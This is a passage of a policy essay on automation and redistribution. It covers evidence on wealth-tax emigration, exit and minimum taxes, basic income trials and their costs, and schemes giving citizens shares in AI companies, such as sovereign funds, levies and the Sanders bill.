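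When a Swedish business owner emigrated, employment in their companies fell by 33% on average, mostly because some of them closed. But other Swedish companies absorbed 45% of the closed ones, and most employees soon found work. Across the whole economy, the emigration caused by one percentage point of wealth tax reduced employment by 0.02% and output by 0.10%.

Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that migration matters less than other kinds of avoidance. For every extra dollar that a higher rate would raise if nobody reacted, the government loses 22 cents to migration and 54 cents to lower saving, avoidance and evasion, which leaves 24 cents. Raising an already substantial wealth tax may therefore be an inefficient way to fund an income floor, even if few people leave. A government that mainly wants smaller fortunes can accept a larger loss of revenue, provided that owners are actually saving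 less and not just declaring less.

Sweden's experience may also understate how founders would react, since the tax exempted the large private stakes that make most founders rich. Norway taxes such stakes, and its recent experience is more worrying. In 2022 it raised its top wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 1.1% and its dividend tax from 31.6% to 35.2%. Blandhol compared households worth more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million) with moderately wealthy households whose wealth tax barely changed. The share of the richer group leaving Norway each year rose from 0.2% to more than 2%, while the other group's share did not change significantly. Revenue at companies whose owners left fell 12.6% relative to companies whose owners stayed.

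In her economic model, departures on this scale eventually reduce wealth tax revenue by more than 80% and national output by 1.3%. The rise in departures is well documented, but the evidence for the forecast is much weaker. Her data end in 2022, so she cannot tell a lasting change from a rush by people who were already thinking of leaving. The dividend tax rose at the same time. Norway's wealth tax still raises about 35 billion kroner a year, according to Working with Norwegians, although a slow decline could take decades to show.

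Less wealthy Norwegians hardly moved. In 2021 the northern municipality of Bø cut its wealth tax rate from 0.85% to 0.35% to become a domestic tax haven. In *Behavioral responses to wealth taxation*, Iacono and Smedsvik (2023) found that few taxpayers moved there, though Bø is remote and might have attracted more if it were near a city. In a later research brief, they add that wealth-tax payers make up 10% of Norway's population but were only 1.8% to 3.3% of those who emigrated each year from 2015 to 2022. This is compatible with Blandhol's findings, because most people who pay the tax own a house and some savings, not a company worth hundreds of millions.

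Moving within a country is easier. The California Budget & Policy Center cites studies of Spanish and Swiss regions in which a one-percentage-point change in the tax rate changed the number of affected taxpayers by 8% to 10%. Some of the Spanish moves were probably fake, because people claimed a second home as their main one. An American state that introduced an annual wealth tax should expect a response closer to these figures than to Sweden's 2%. The federal government is in a better position because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

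### Charging people who leave

An exit tax is a charge on wealthy residents who move abroad. Many countries treat the move as if the person had sold her shares that day and tax the gain. Others keep former residents liable for tax for some years. Norway normally does this for three years, but its treaty with Switzerland ends the liability on the day of the move, which helps explain why so many rich Norwegians choose Switzerland.

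Blandhol simulated an exit tax of 1% of the market value of the owner's company. In her model, fewer owners left, especially among the most productive, and the combined effect of the wealth tax and the exit tax on output became slightly positive. This effect is surprisingly large for a charge about equal to one year of the Norwegian wealth tax. An owner who expects to escape a 2% tax for ten years saves about 18% of her fortune, so an exit tax would have to be around 18% to remove the incentive completely.

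Exit taxes can also backfire. A founder who expects her company to become very valuable may leave while it is still worth little, or start it somewhere else. A country can reduce this problem by taxing only the gain that arose while she lived there and by letting her pay when she sells, as California's deferral contract does. The country then depends on other countries to help collect the tax.

### A minimum tax on billionaires

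If enough countries had the same tax, people would have less to gain by leaving. The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed a common minimum tax in a 2024 report for Brazil's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Every billionaire would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, with income tax counting towards the total. A billionaire with $10 billion who had paid $30 million in income tax would owe another $170 million, while one who had paid $200 million would owe nothing more. Countries that joined could also tax people who moved to countries that had not.

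The proposal is easier to defend than an ordinary wealth tax because it affects only people who pay unusually little tax. Galle and colleagues cite an estimate that the richest Americans paid total taxes equal to 1.3% of their wealth in 2018–2020, down from 3.1% in the 1980s. But a 2% minimum would do little to limit fortunes, since one that grows 20% a year before tax would still grow at least 17.6%.

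In 2024 the G20 leaders agreed to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively, but did not adopt a minimum rate. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, had already rejected a global scheme. In February 2025 the French National Assembly passed a national minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million, which people who left the country would still owe for five years. The Senate rejected it in June, and the Assembly voted it down in October during the budget debate. At the end of 2025, neither France nor the G20 as a group had such a tax.

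### Why automation could make capital more mobile

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this kind of cooperation more necessary and harder. Owners rarely move a factory, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she earns 5% a year and invests all her earnings in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there as in the higher-tax country after about eight years. If automated factories earned 100% a year, this would take about seven months. It would take even less time if machines became obsolete quickly, because she could replace them abroad.

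Capital also stays put today because it needs workers, often with rare skills. A factory that needs no workers could operate in an empty desert, and perhaps eventually at sea or in space, outside any country's borders.

This threatens taxes on factories and data centres more than it threatens a wealth tax on residents. A Californian who builds her robots in Oman still owns them, and California can still tax her if it can find out what they are worth. But automation might also make it easier for the owners themselves to leave. Norwegian companies lost revenue when their owners emigrated, which gives an owner some reason to stay. A company run by AI systems would probably not lose revenue when its owner left.

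Most tax havens today have few people and small economies, so larger countries can punish them with little harm to themselves. Trammell and Patel point out that this could change if growth came from capital alone. A country that attracted enough capital with low taxes might outgrow all the others and become too powerful to punish. They hope AI will make agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call that hope tenuous. Governments that want a common tax on large fortunes therefore have good reason to negotiate it while production still depends on workers and low-tax countries still depend on trade with other countries.

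## Setting an income floor

Once a government has a source of revenue, it has to decide what form the floor should take, how high to set it and how fast to raise it. The best form depends on how many people still work.

### Four kinds of floor

A negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum, as a universal basic income does, but the payment shrinks as earnings rise. When someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one, wage insurance makes up part of the difference, usually for a year or two. Under universal basic services, the state supplies necessities for free. Trammell and Ho use that term for a welfare state that covers food and housing as well as schools and hospitals.

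Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year until software takes over much of her occupation. The basic income pays her $12,000 a year. The negative income tax guarantees $12,000 and withdraws 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns, and the wage insurance covers half of her lost pay.

| Her situation | Basic income | Negative income tax | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her job | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
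| Moves to a job that pays $36,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| Earns $10,000 from occasional work | $12,000 | $7,000 | $25,000, if the scheme covers part-time work |
| Finds no work | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

Wage insurance suits the kind of slow automation that pushed telephone operators into lower-paid jobs. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) studied an American scheme for people who had lost jobs to foreign trade, comparing workers just above and just below its minimum age of 50. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years. But the scheme pays nothing to people who don't find a job, so it would be useless after full automation.

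A negative income tax costs less than a basic income because it concentrates the money on people who earn little. But the bookkeeper keeps only half of each extra dollar she earns, and she gains 50 cents from every dollar she hides. The US government tested the idea in four experiments between 1968 and 1980. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) lists the experiments' flaws, including botched randomisation, participants who dropped out and systematic misreporting of income.

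A basic income and a negative income tax can leave people with the same amount of money. If a 12% income tax pays for a $12,000 basic income, someone who earns $60,000 pays $7,200 in tax and gains $4,800 overall. A negative income tax that started at $12,000 and withdrew 12 cents per dollar earned would also pay her $4,800. The main practical difference is timing, because a basic income is already arriving when she loses her job, while a negative income tax can't pay her more until the government learns that her earnings have fallen. As automation spread, the cost of a negative income tax would rise by up to $120 billion a year for every 10 million people who lost all their earnings. After full automation the difference in timing would fade, because a negative income tax would pay nearly everyone the full amount.

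Cash lets people buy what they want. Trammell and Ho give three standard reasons for providing something directly instead: people may choose badly, their choices may affect others, or the state may be able to supply it more cheaply in bulk. Automation adds another reason, because if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, $12,000 in cash will rent less space each year, while a public flat will stay the same size. Direct provision therefore makes most sense for things like housing and health care, whose future cost is hard to predict, but it means that officials decide where people live and which treatments they get.

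### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults and a national income of roughly $27 trillion, or $100,000 per adult. Paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, which is 12% of national income and a little under half of current federal spending.

This gross cost includes money that people would pay in tax and get straight back. The net cost is the amount that moves from people who lose to people who gain. The table assumes a new 12% tax on all income and sorts adults into five groups of equal size. Their incomes are illustrative, chosen to give a Gini coefficient of about 0.4.

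| Group of adults | Average income | New tax | Gain or loss after the $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $25,000 | $3,000 | +$9,000 |
| Second fifth | $50,000 | $6,000 | +$6,000 |
| Middle fifth | $75,000 | $9,000 | +$3,000 |
| Fourth fifth | $110,000 | $13,200 | −$1,200 |
| Richest fifth | $240,000 | $28,800 | −$16,800 |

The top two groups lose $972 billion between them, so the net cost is 3.6% of national income. This figure measures how much the policy redistributes. But the gross cost determines the tax rate on everyone's next dollar of income, which comes on top of existing taxes. The real rate would also be higher than 12%, because national income includes profits that companies retain and other income that never appears on a personal tax return. If the tax applied to only 60% of national income, the rate would have to be 20%.

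An income of $12,000 is below the official poverty line for a person living alone, which is about $16,000. A $16,000 floor would cost 16% of national income gross and 4.8% net. Counting state pensions towards the floor would reduce the cost. There are about 60 million pensioners, so the gross cost of a $12,000 floor would fall to 9.3% of national income, but most pensioners would gain nothing.

### Why the effect on inequality depends on who pays

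Growiec and colleagues point out that a basic income alone does not narrow the gaps between incomes, because it raises everyone's income by the same amount. The narrowing comes from the tax that funds it. For example, a group might consist of nine workers who earn $60,000 each and one owner who receives $460,000 from capital. All ten get $12,000, funded by a tax on the group. The workers spend everything they have, while the owner spends $100,000 a year including tax.

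| Tax that pays for the basic income | Each worker ends up with | The owner ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages (22%) | $58,700 | $472,000 |
| Tax on consumption (16% of spending) | $60,400 | $456,000 |
| Tax on all income (12%) | $64,800 | $416,800 |
| Tax on capital income (26%) | $72,000 | $352,000 |

With a wage tax, the basic income makes the workers poorer and the owner richer. A consumption tax leaves both almost where they started. Even in the last row, the owner still owns all the capital. These figures assume that nobody changes how much they work, save or invest. If Albrecht is right that taxes on capital eventually lower wages, the last row would look less generous after some years, at least while the economy still needed workers.

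### Keeping up with growth

A fixed payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so the law needs a rule for raising it. Suppose national income per adult grows 5% a year after inflation for 20 years, while the capital share rises from 35% to 63%. Capital income then grows about 8% a year. The table shows the value of a $12,000 payment after those 20 years, in today's prices.

| Payment rises with | Payment after 20 years | Share of national income | Share of capital income |
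|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | $12,000 | 4.5% | 7% |
| Output | $31,800 | 12% | 19% |
| Capital income | $57,300 | 21.6% | 34% |

A payment tied to prices would end up 79% lower than one tied to capital income, and a payment tied to output would end up 44% lower. With ordinary growth of 2% and a steady capital share, payments tied to output and to capital income would be the same, and a payment tied to prices would be about a third lower.

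Indexing the floor to prices is defensible if the floor is meant only to prevent hardship, since a $12,000 payment would keep its purchasing power. It is a poor rule if people have no other income, because they would gain nothing from growth while owners became several times richer. Linking the payment to output closes most of this gap. The remaining gap is limited, because capital income cannot outgrow output for long once it makes up nearly all of output.

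Linking the payment to capital income has a drawback too, because profits fall sharply in recessions. A sensible rule might tie the payment to a five-year average of capital income and ensure that it at least keeps pace with prices. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to resist any such link and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. A legislature would probably meet less resistance if it adopted the rule early, while the three versions still cost about the same.

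### Whether people stop working

Several trials have tested what people do with regular cash payments. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest recent one in the United States. The charities GiveDirectly and Mein Grundeinkommen paid for trials in Kenya and Germany, respectively.

| Place | Payment | Who received it | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois | $1,000 a month for three years | 1,000 people on low incomes; 2,000 others got $50 a month | Share in the labour market down 4.1 points; 1–2 fewer hours a week |
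| Finland | €560 a month for two years, replacing unemployment benefit | 2,000 unemployed people; about 173,000 others stayed on ordinary benefits | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, which could be chance |
| Kenya | About $0.75 a day for 12 years | Every adult in 44 villages; 100 villages got nothing | No overall change; a shift from wage work to self-employment |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for three years | 107 people living alone; 1,580 others got no payments | No change in employment; about 1.3 fewer hours a week |
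| Alaska | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Every resident since 1982 | No change in employment; part-time work up 1.8 points |

In the American trial, Vivalt and colleagues found that household income from other sources fell by 28 cents for every dollar of cash, partly because recipients' partners also worked less. A family that received $12,000 was therefore about $8,600 better off. People spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Critics can fairly say that the payments bought free time and little that would raise later earnings, though defenders can answer that an income floor is partly meant to give people the power to work a little less.

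*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports no change in employment among 107 recipients in Germany. With so few recipients, the study could rule out only changes of more than five percentage points, so it could have missed a drop like the one in the US trial. It estimates that shorter hours cost the German state 7.5% of the money paid out. If American taxes took 30% of the income lost in the US trial, the equivalent US figure would be about 8%. For a $3.24 trillion programme, these rates imply a loss of $240 billion to $270 billion a year, which is a real cost but far less than a collapse in work would cause.

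Finland tested a payment that roughly matched recipients' existing benefits, but they kept it if they found a job and no longer had to prove that they were looking for one. According to *The Finnish Basic Income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment* (2021), a press release from the state research institute VATT, the effective tax on taking a job at €2,000 a month fell from 66% to 43%. Recipients worked barely more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, but they kept using job-search services after these became voluntary. The gain in the second year was larger, at 6.6 days, though a 2018 reform of ordinary benefits makes it hard to interpret. For long-unemployed people, neither the threat of sanctions nor the reward for working seems to have been the main factor in whether they worked.

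Alaska's dividend comes closest to a permanent payment. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it. Employment held up, and they suggest this was because residents spent the dividend locally, which created jobs, especially in businesses that serve nearby customers, such as shops and restaurants. Small trials miss this effect. But the dividend is roughly an eighth of a $12,000 floor, so it is weak evidence of how people would react to an income they could almost live on.

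### Businesses and well-being

The Kenyan trial covered whole villages, so it could also detect the effect of neighbours' spending. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) compares three payment schedules after about two years. One group of villages expected payments for 12 years, another expected them for only two, and a third had received the two-year total as a lump sum. By then, all three had received about the same amount. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

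In the villages promised payments for 12 years, the number of non-farm businesses rose 25% and their net revenues nearly doubled. The lump sum helped business at least as much, and the two-year payments helped noticeably less. A plausible reason is that a shop needs stock and premises all at once. A lump sum pays for these directly, and people who trust that money will keep coming can risk their savings on them. This suggests that a floor encourages more enterprise if recipients believe it will last. American recipients became more interested in starting a business but did not start more of them, perhaps because $1,000 buys much less of a business in Dallas than a comparable sum does in a Kenyan village.

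Cash improved mental health in Kenya too, though less in the lump-sum villages, where people had no further payments to rely on. In Germany, *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found that life satisfaction rose enough to lift an average person above about two-thirds of the comparison group. Recipients saved a third of the money, slept longer and saw more of their friends. Their gains had hardly faded 18 months after the payments ended. By contrast, *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large but short-lived improvements in stress and access to food in the American trial.

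Bohmann and colleagues argue that German recipients lived alone and controlled all the money, whereas American households had three members on average. German recipients also had health insurance and a stronger safety net. Both explanations are plausible, but no trial has varied household size or health insurance to test them. The German sample is small and was drawn from two million volunteers, who may have been unusually keen on the idea.

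*Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, reports that recipients were more satisfied and less mentally strained than the comparison group, although most of them had no more to live on. Removing the paperwork and the threat of sanctions may have been enough to improve their well-being without extra money, and a government could do that at very little cost.

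### Whether cash changes voting

If citizens can no longer strike, their votes matter more, so it is useful to know whether an income floor affects turnout. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen's *Policy feedback and voter turnout* linked the Finnish trial to official voting records. Recipients' turnout in local elections was about three percentage points higher than the comparison group's 36%. Among people who vote only sometimes, the increase was six to eight points, and the effect persisted in a national election after the trial. Recipients who found a job, and so had more money, did not vote more than those who did not find one. The researchers therefore attribute the effect to how the state treated people, which increased their trust in politics, though this comparison is weaker evidence than the trial itself.

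The American trial found no such effect. According to *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, $1,000 a month changed neither turnout nor most political opinions, including support for democracy. Some recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for government help. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that cash from a charity may give people no reason to think differently about the state, which fits the Finnish explanation well.

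Alaska's state-funded dividend seems to raise voter turnout. Loeffler (2023), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, found that turnout rose after the dividend began. James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, estimate that increasing the dividend by 10%, or about $190, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mostly among young and poor people. Some of this effect may be due to timing, because the cheque arrives a month before election day. Neither study shows that higher turnout made governments more responsive to the new voters.

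### What no trial has tested

No country has a permanent universal basic income, as Growiec and colleagues note, and the trials differ from one in length and total payment. The American trial paid $36,000 over three years, whereas the same payments over 40 years would total $480,000. People might keep a job through a three-year trial but leave it if the money were guaranteed for life. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients spent nearly all of the money as they received it, which suggests that they were not saving it for later years. The trial's short duration may therefore distort the results less than expected, but this is uncertain.

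These programs also did not test the large new tax that would come with a national floor. Donors funded three of the trials, the Finnish state spread the cost of 2,000 recipients over the whole country, and Alaska draws on oil wealth. That tax could discourage work or investment more than the payment does. The German trial paid 107 people, too few to affect wages or rents. In Kenya, where whole villages received money, wages rose and shop prices did not detectably change, but a village can meet extra demand by buying from the next town, which a whole country cannot do.

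The largest gap in this evidence is that every recipient lived in an economy that still needed workers. If machines did all the work, the effect of a basic income on well-being would matter far more than the hour or two less that recipients worked. The German recipients, whose well-being improved, mostly kept their jobs. Bohmann and colleagues think this probably helped, because a job also provides a daily routine, company and status. The Finnish recipients were out of work and still felt better, but they lived among people with jobs and could hope to find one.

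## Giving citizens capital

A government can make citizens part-owners of companies instead of taxing the companies to pay everyone an income. Under universal basic capital, each person would hold shares and receive the dividends. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state would hold the shares and decide how to spend the returns.

### How much control each scheme gives

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the gains from AI by how much control they give citizens over capital.

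| Scheme | Who owns the capital | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Its present owners | Hope that the owners keep giving |
| Basic income | Its present owners | Elect politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Partly the state | Also influence companies through the state's votes as a shareholder |
| Basic capital | Partly each citizen | Vote as shareholders and collect dividends without going through the state |
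| Basic capital with kill switches | Partly each citizen, down to particular machines | Also switch the machines off |

Owning shares helps most when companies can move abroad. If an AI company leaves for Oman, the country it left may lose the tax revenue that paid for a basic income, but a fund with 20% of the shares would still receive 20% of the dividends.

The ranking is not strict. One vote among 340 million equal shareholders has almost no influence unless people organise, so Trammell and Ho accept that an assertive, democratically run fund might give citizens more control than individually owned shares.

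They include kill switches mainly to show how far the idea could go. If 1,000 people each owned one robot in a warehouse and 300 of them switched theirs off, the warehouse would lose about 30% of its capacity, much as it would in a strike. This would restore some of the leverage citizens lose when nobody needs their work. But a hacker or a hostile state might also be able to trigger the switches, and rich owners could build machines without them.

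### Letting people buy capital themselves

People who want the security of capital could use a basic income to buy it. One person might buy voting shares, another might buy a small farm, and a third might spend everything, trusting that the next payment will arrive. Cash also suits people in debt. A family that pays 20% interest on a credit card gains more by paying off the card than by holding shares that return 7%.

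Trammell and Ho argue that the reasons for providing services directly can also apply to capital. People may save too little, and recipients in the American cash trial spent nearly all of the money. A fund acting for millions of people can also buy into private companies, most of which are closed to small investors.

The strongest argument for giving people capital they cannot easily sell is that wide ownership makes it harder for a few people to dominate politics. When someone keeps her shares, almost all of that benefit goes to other people, so she may sell even if everyone would be better off if nobody did.

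### Where the shares could come from

Companies could donate shares, or the state could take them by law. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time levy of half the shares in each of the leading AI companies. Gardels, in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, describes several yearly levies, including Altman's proposal that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value. Gardels presents such plans as an alternative to taxing the rich, but a compulsory levy takes wealth from shareholders just as a wealth tax does, and rich people own most of the shares.

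In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning propose letting companies contribute shares in return for public help. A trucking firm, for example, might give shares in exchange for permission to run driverless lorries. This could make contributions easier to obtain, but it would also give the government a reason to approve unsafe lorries.

Huang, who works at Anthropic, and Manning make a better argument about timing. If a government waits until AI has concentrated wealth, the owners may be strong enough to refuse to share it. Citizens who already own shares do not have to win the case for redistribution every year, although they still need courts that protect their property.

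A country that imports its AI could base the levy on companies' domestic sales, a proposal that Growiec and colleagues cite. Under a 2% levy, an American company that made a tenth of its sales in Britain would owe a British fund 0.2% of its shares each year. Moving its headquarters would not reduce the bill, though the United States might retaliate as it has against digital taxes.

### A levy of 2% a year

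One of the plans Gardels describes would require large listed companies to contribute 2% of their value in shares every year. If the fund never sells, its stake after *n* years is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The stake is about 18% after 10 years and 33% after 20. This is a little less than simple addition would give, because each new issue also dilutes the shares the fund already holds.

| Levy | Fund's stake after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
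|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year, up to a total of 5% | 4.9% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% a year | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 2.5% a year | 22% | 40% | 64% |

The company keeps all its cash, which is an advantage over an ordinary tax for a young AI developer that is losing money, but its investors still pay. Suppose they require a 7% annual return and expect the company's total dividends to grow by 3% a year. A permanent 2% levy cuts the growth of dividends per share to about 1%, so the share price falls by about a third as soon as investors believe the levy will last. Founders and pension savers who own the shares at that point bear most of the loss.

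The levy also discourages some new projects. Shareholders who require a 7% return would want a data centre to earn about 9%, because they give up 2% of their claim on its profits each year. Highly profitable AI projects would still go ahead, but some ordinary factories would not be built. Growiec and colleagues mention the hope that basic capital could spare an economy the most damaging taxes on capital. That is plausible if the state acquires shares only once, but a yearly levy is itself a tax on capital. The fund could make up for some of the lost investment by reinvesting its dividends, but it would pay citizens less in the meantime.

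These payments would be small at first. If the covered companies were worth $50 trillion and the fund paid out 4% of its holdings a year, each of 270 million American adults would get about $1,400 a year after 10 years and $2,500 a year after 20. To pay each adult $12,000 a year, the fund would need $81 trillion, or three times the national income. A levy therefore cannot replace an income floor soon. But if AI made the companies five times as valuable, the fund's 33% stake would pay each adult about $12,300 a year without any change in the law.

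### Who votes the shares

After 20 years, the fund would be the largest shareholder in most of the companies. If it could vote as it liked, a single board would have great influence over all of them, including those that compete with each other. The fund might prefer that they compete less, because a price war between two AI developers would hurt both of its investments.

Under the Sanders bill, the voting shares would go to a commission whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a statement from the senator's office, describes seven members chosen from a bipartisan list, who could block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders wants citizens to be able to refuse dangerous developments in AI, and a large shareholder can do this faster than a legislature. But the same votes could help a president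 punish a company whose chatbot criticised him. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* similarly criticises the commission's power.

Non-voting shares would avoid that danger but preserve the founders' power. A founder who starts with 30% of the shares would own 20% after 20 years of the 2% levy but still cast 30% of the votes. Even ordinary voting shares may not reduce founders' power enough. A founder who owns 13% of the company but has 60% of the votes through special shares would still have 49% of the votes after 20 years, while the fund would own a third of the company and have only 19%.

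Citizens could instead direct the votes themselves, perhaps by choosing among several independent managers. If each manager cast the votes of the people who chose it, neither a president nor a single board would control the whole block. Many people would probably never choose a manager, so the default manager would matter a great deal.

### Whether people can sell or borrow against their stakes

Suppose every citizen receives an equal number of shares, and each year citizens sell 5% of the shares they still hold to pay rent or medical bills. They would own 60% of the original shares after 10 years and 36% after 20. The buyers would mostly be people with money to spare. For someone behind on the rent, $10,000 today is more useful than a dividend of $500 a year. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens tradable vouchers for shares in state companies, and many quickly sold them for little.

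Growiec and colleagues conclude that basic capital would stop reducing inequality if people could transfer or accumulate their stakes. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans secured against the shares, because a lender could otherwise take them when the borrower failed to repay. Trammell and Ho point out that American law already stops people from borrowing against their future state pensions. Gardels's 2% plan would lock the shares up for at least 20 years, which would only delay sales.

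Inheritance can concentrate stakes too, since an only child might inherit those of four grandparents. In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a compromise, which Growiec and colleagues cite. Citizens would receive coupons that they could exchange for shares in companies or funds but never for cash, and their holdings would return to the state when they died. This would let people move their holdings out of a badly run company while remaining owners.

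A stake that nobody can sell or use to vote looks a lot like a basic income tied to profits. It may still be harder to abolish than a basic income if the law treats it as private property, because the US government would normally have to compensate the owners.

### Which companies to include

A levy on listed companies alone would have missed xAI until June 2026 and would give other developers a reason to stay private. The Sanders bill avoids both problems by covering companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI-related business, which includes data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, according to The Trusted Professional. As with a wealth tax paid in shares, nobody would have to value a private company.

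Getting money out of a private company is harder. It may pay no dividends for years, and its founder could pay herself an enormous salary or license its AI model cheaply to another company she owns. A public fund would therefore need the right to inspect the company's accounts and challenge such deals.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI business from the rest of their operations, so that the tax applied only to the AI part. That is workable for a retailer that owns a cloud computing division but much harder for a search engine that uses AI to answer every query. A levy on all large companies would not require this separation. It would also apply to a bank that made its profits by replacing staff with AI bought from another company.

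### Alaska's shrinking dividend

Alaska used to base its yearly dividend on a formula tied to the performance of the state's oil-funded investments. Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers came to see this formula as unaffordable and abandoned it within the last decade, so politicians now choose the amount during budget negotiations.

The dividend then had to compete with the state's other spending. In 2021 the governor proposed $2,350, and legislative negotiators agreed on less than half of that, according to Alaska Public Media's *This year’s Alaska Permanent Fund dividends would be $1,100 under budget compromise* (2021). Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024) reports that negotiators gave the dividend 25% of the money the legislature drew from the fund in 2024. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the lowest after inflation since the payments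 began, according to Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*.

The compromise budget of May 2026 kept the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs. Sabbatini reports in the Juneau Independent that it also raised education funding by $144 million, or about $200 for each Alaskan. Legislators who preferred schools to larger dividends had a reasonable case, especially in a state without an income tax. Still, an ordinary budget vote was enough to cut the payment, even though almost every voter receives it.

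Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend. The state has therefore kept its capital while citizens' claim on the returns has weakened. A country that wants a dependable dividend would have to protect the payment too, for example by writing the dividend formula into the constitution or registering the shares in citizens' own names.

### Norway's fund

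Huang and Manning note that Norway taxes oil profits at 78%. Its national fund invests the state's oil revenue abroad, with the finance ministry setting the strategy and the central bank managing the money. Norges Bank Investment Management (2026) valued the fund at 22,683 billion kroner in June 2026. The government spends part of the returns on public services and pays no personal dividends, so the fund helps pay for a floor without giving individual citizens capital of their own.

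The Norwegian fund earned 4.3% a year after inflation and costs from 1998 to 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management. If an AI fund earned the same and paid out 5% of its value each year, as the Sanders bill would allow, it would shrink by just under 1% a year after inflation. Returns also vary widely. The Norwegian fund lost 636 billion kroner on its investments in the first quarter of 2026 but ended the half-year with a gain of 1,753 billion.

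Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in more than 8,500 companies, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund says it earned US$103bil in Q3* (2025). Spreading the money this widely protects Norwegians from the failure of any one industry. It also keeps most stakes too small for the government to run the companies.

A fund that owned only AI companies would take much more risk. Some of that risk could be useful, because the shares should pay most if AI takes over people's work, when citizens would most need the money. But if investment in AI collapsed and caused a recession, people could lose their jobs and their dividends at the same time. Owning shares across the whole economy seems safer, since the fund would also receive gains that went to companies using AI.

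### Child investment accounts

The United States now has a small form of basic capital for children. On October 1, 2026, the Treasury finished automatically enrolling them in Trump Accounts, which are tax-favoured investment accounts. *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that more than 60 million additional children received an account, so every eligible child under 18 with a Social Security number now has one. Only children born from 2025 to 2028 qualify for a $1,000 government deposit, and a parent has to claim the account through an app before the Treasury pays the money.

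Families can add up to $5,000 a year, so the accounts may make ownership less equal. At a return of 5% after inflation, the government's $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday. If the family also adds $5,000 every year, the account reaches about $143,000. The automatic deposit would have to be much larger, or the limit on family contributions much lower, for the scheme to make ownership more equal.

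Gardels proposes to continue the deposits after 2028 with a yearly levy of about 1% on the market value of large technology companies, which they could pay in shares. The accounts would make this easier because the government can already use them to deliver shares to children, though adults would need their own.

### Public stakes in AI companies in late 2026

Proposals to give the American public part of the AI industry now come from both parties and AI companies, but none has become law. The Sanders bill is the most ambitious. Sanders's office estimates that its fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

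That payment looks doubtful. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, that the money would come from company dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms make no profit. If the companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per American. The fund would also bear half of any fall in the companies' value, contrary to the statement by Sanders's office that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The public would, however, have paid nothing for the shares.

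Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that companies or shareholders might challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional.

The alternative is for AI companies to give shares voluntarily. OpenAI has floated giving the government a 5% stake, on the understanding that other developers would do the same, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* found no sign in July that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join. The shares might go into Trump Accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). If every company the Sanders bill covers gave 5%, the public would own about $700 billion of shares by his office's valuation,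 and a 4% annual payout would give each American $82 a year.

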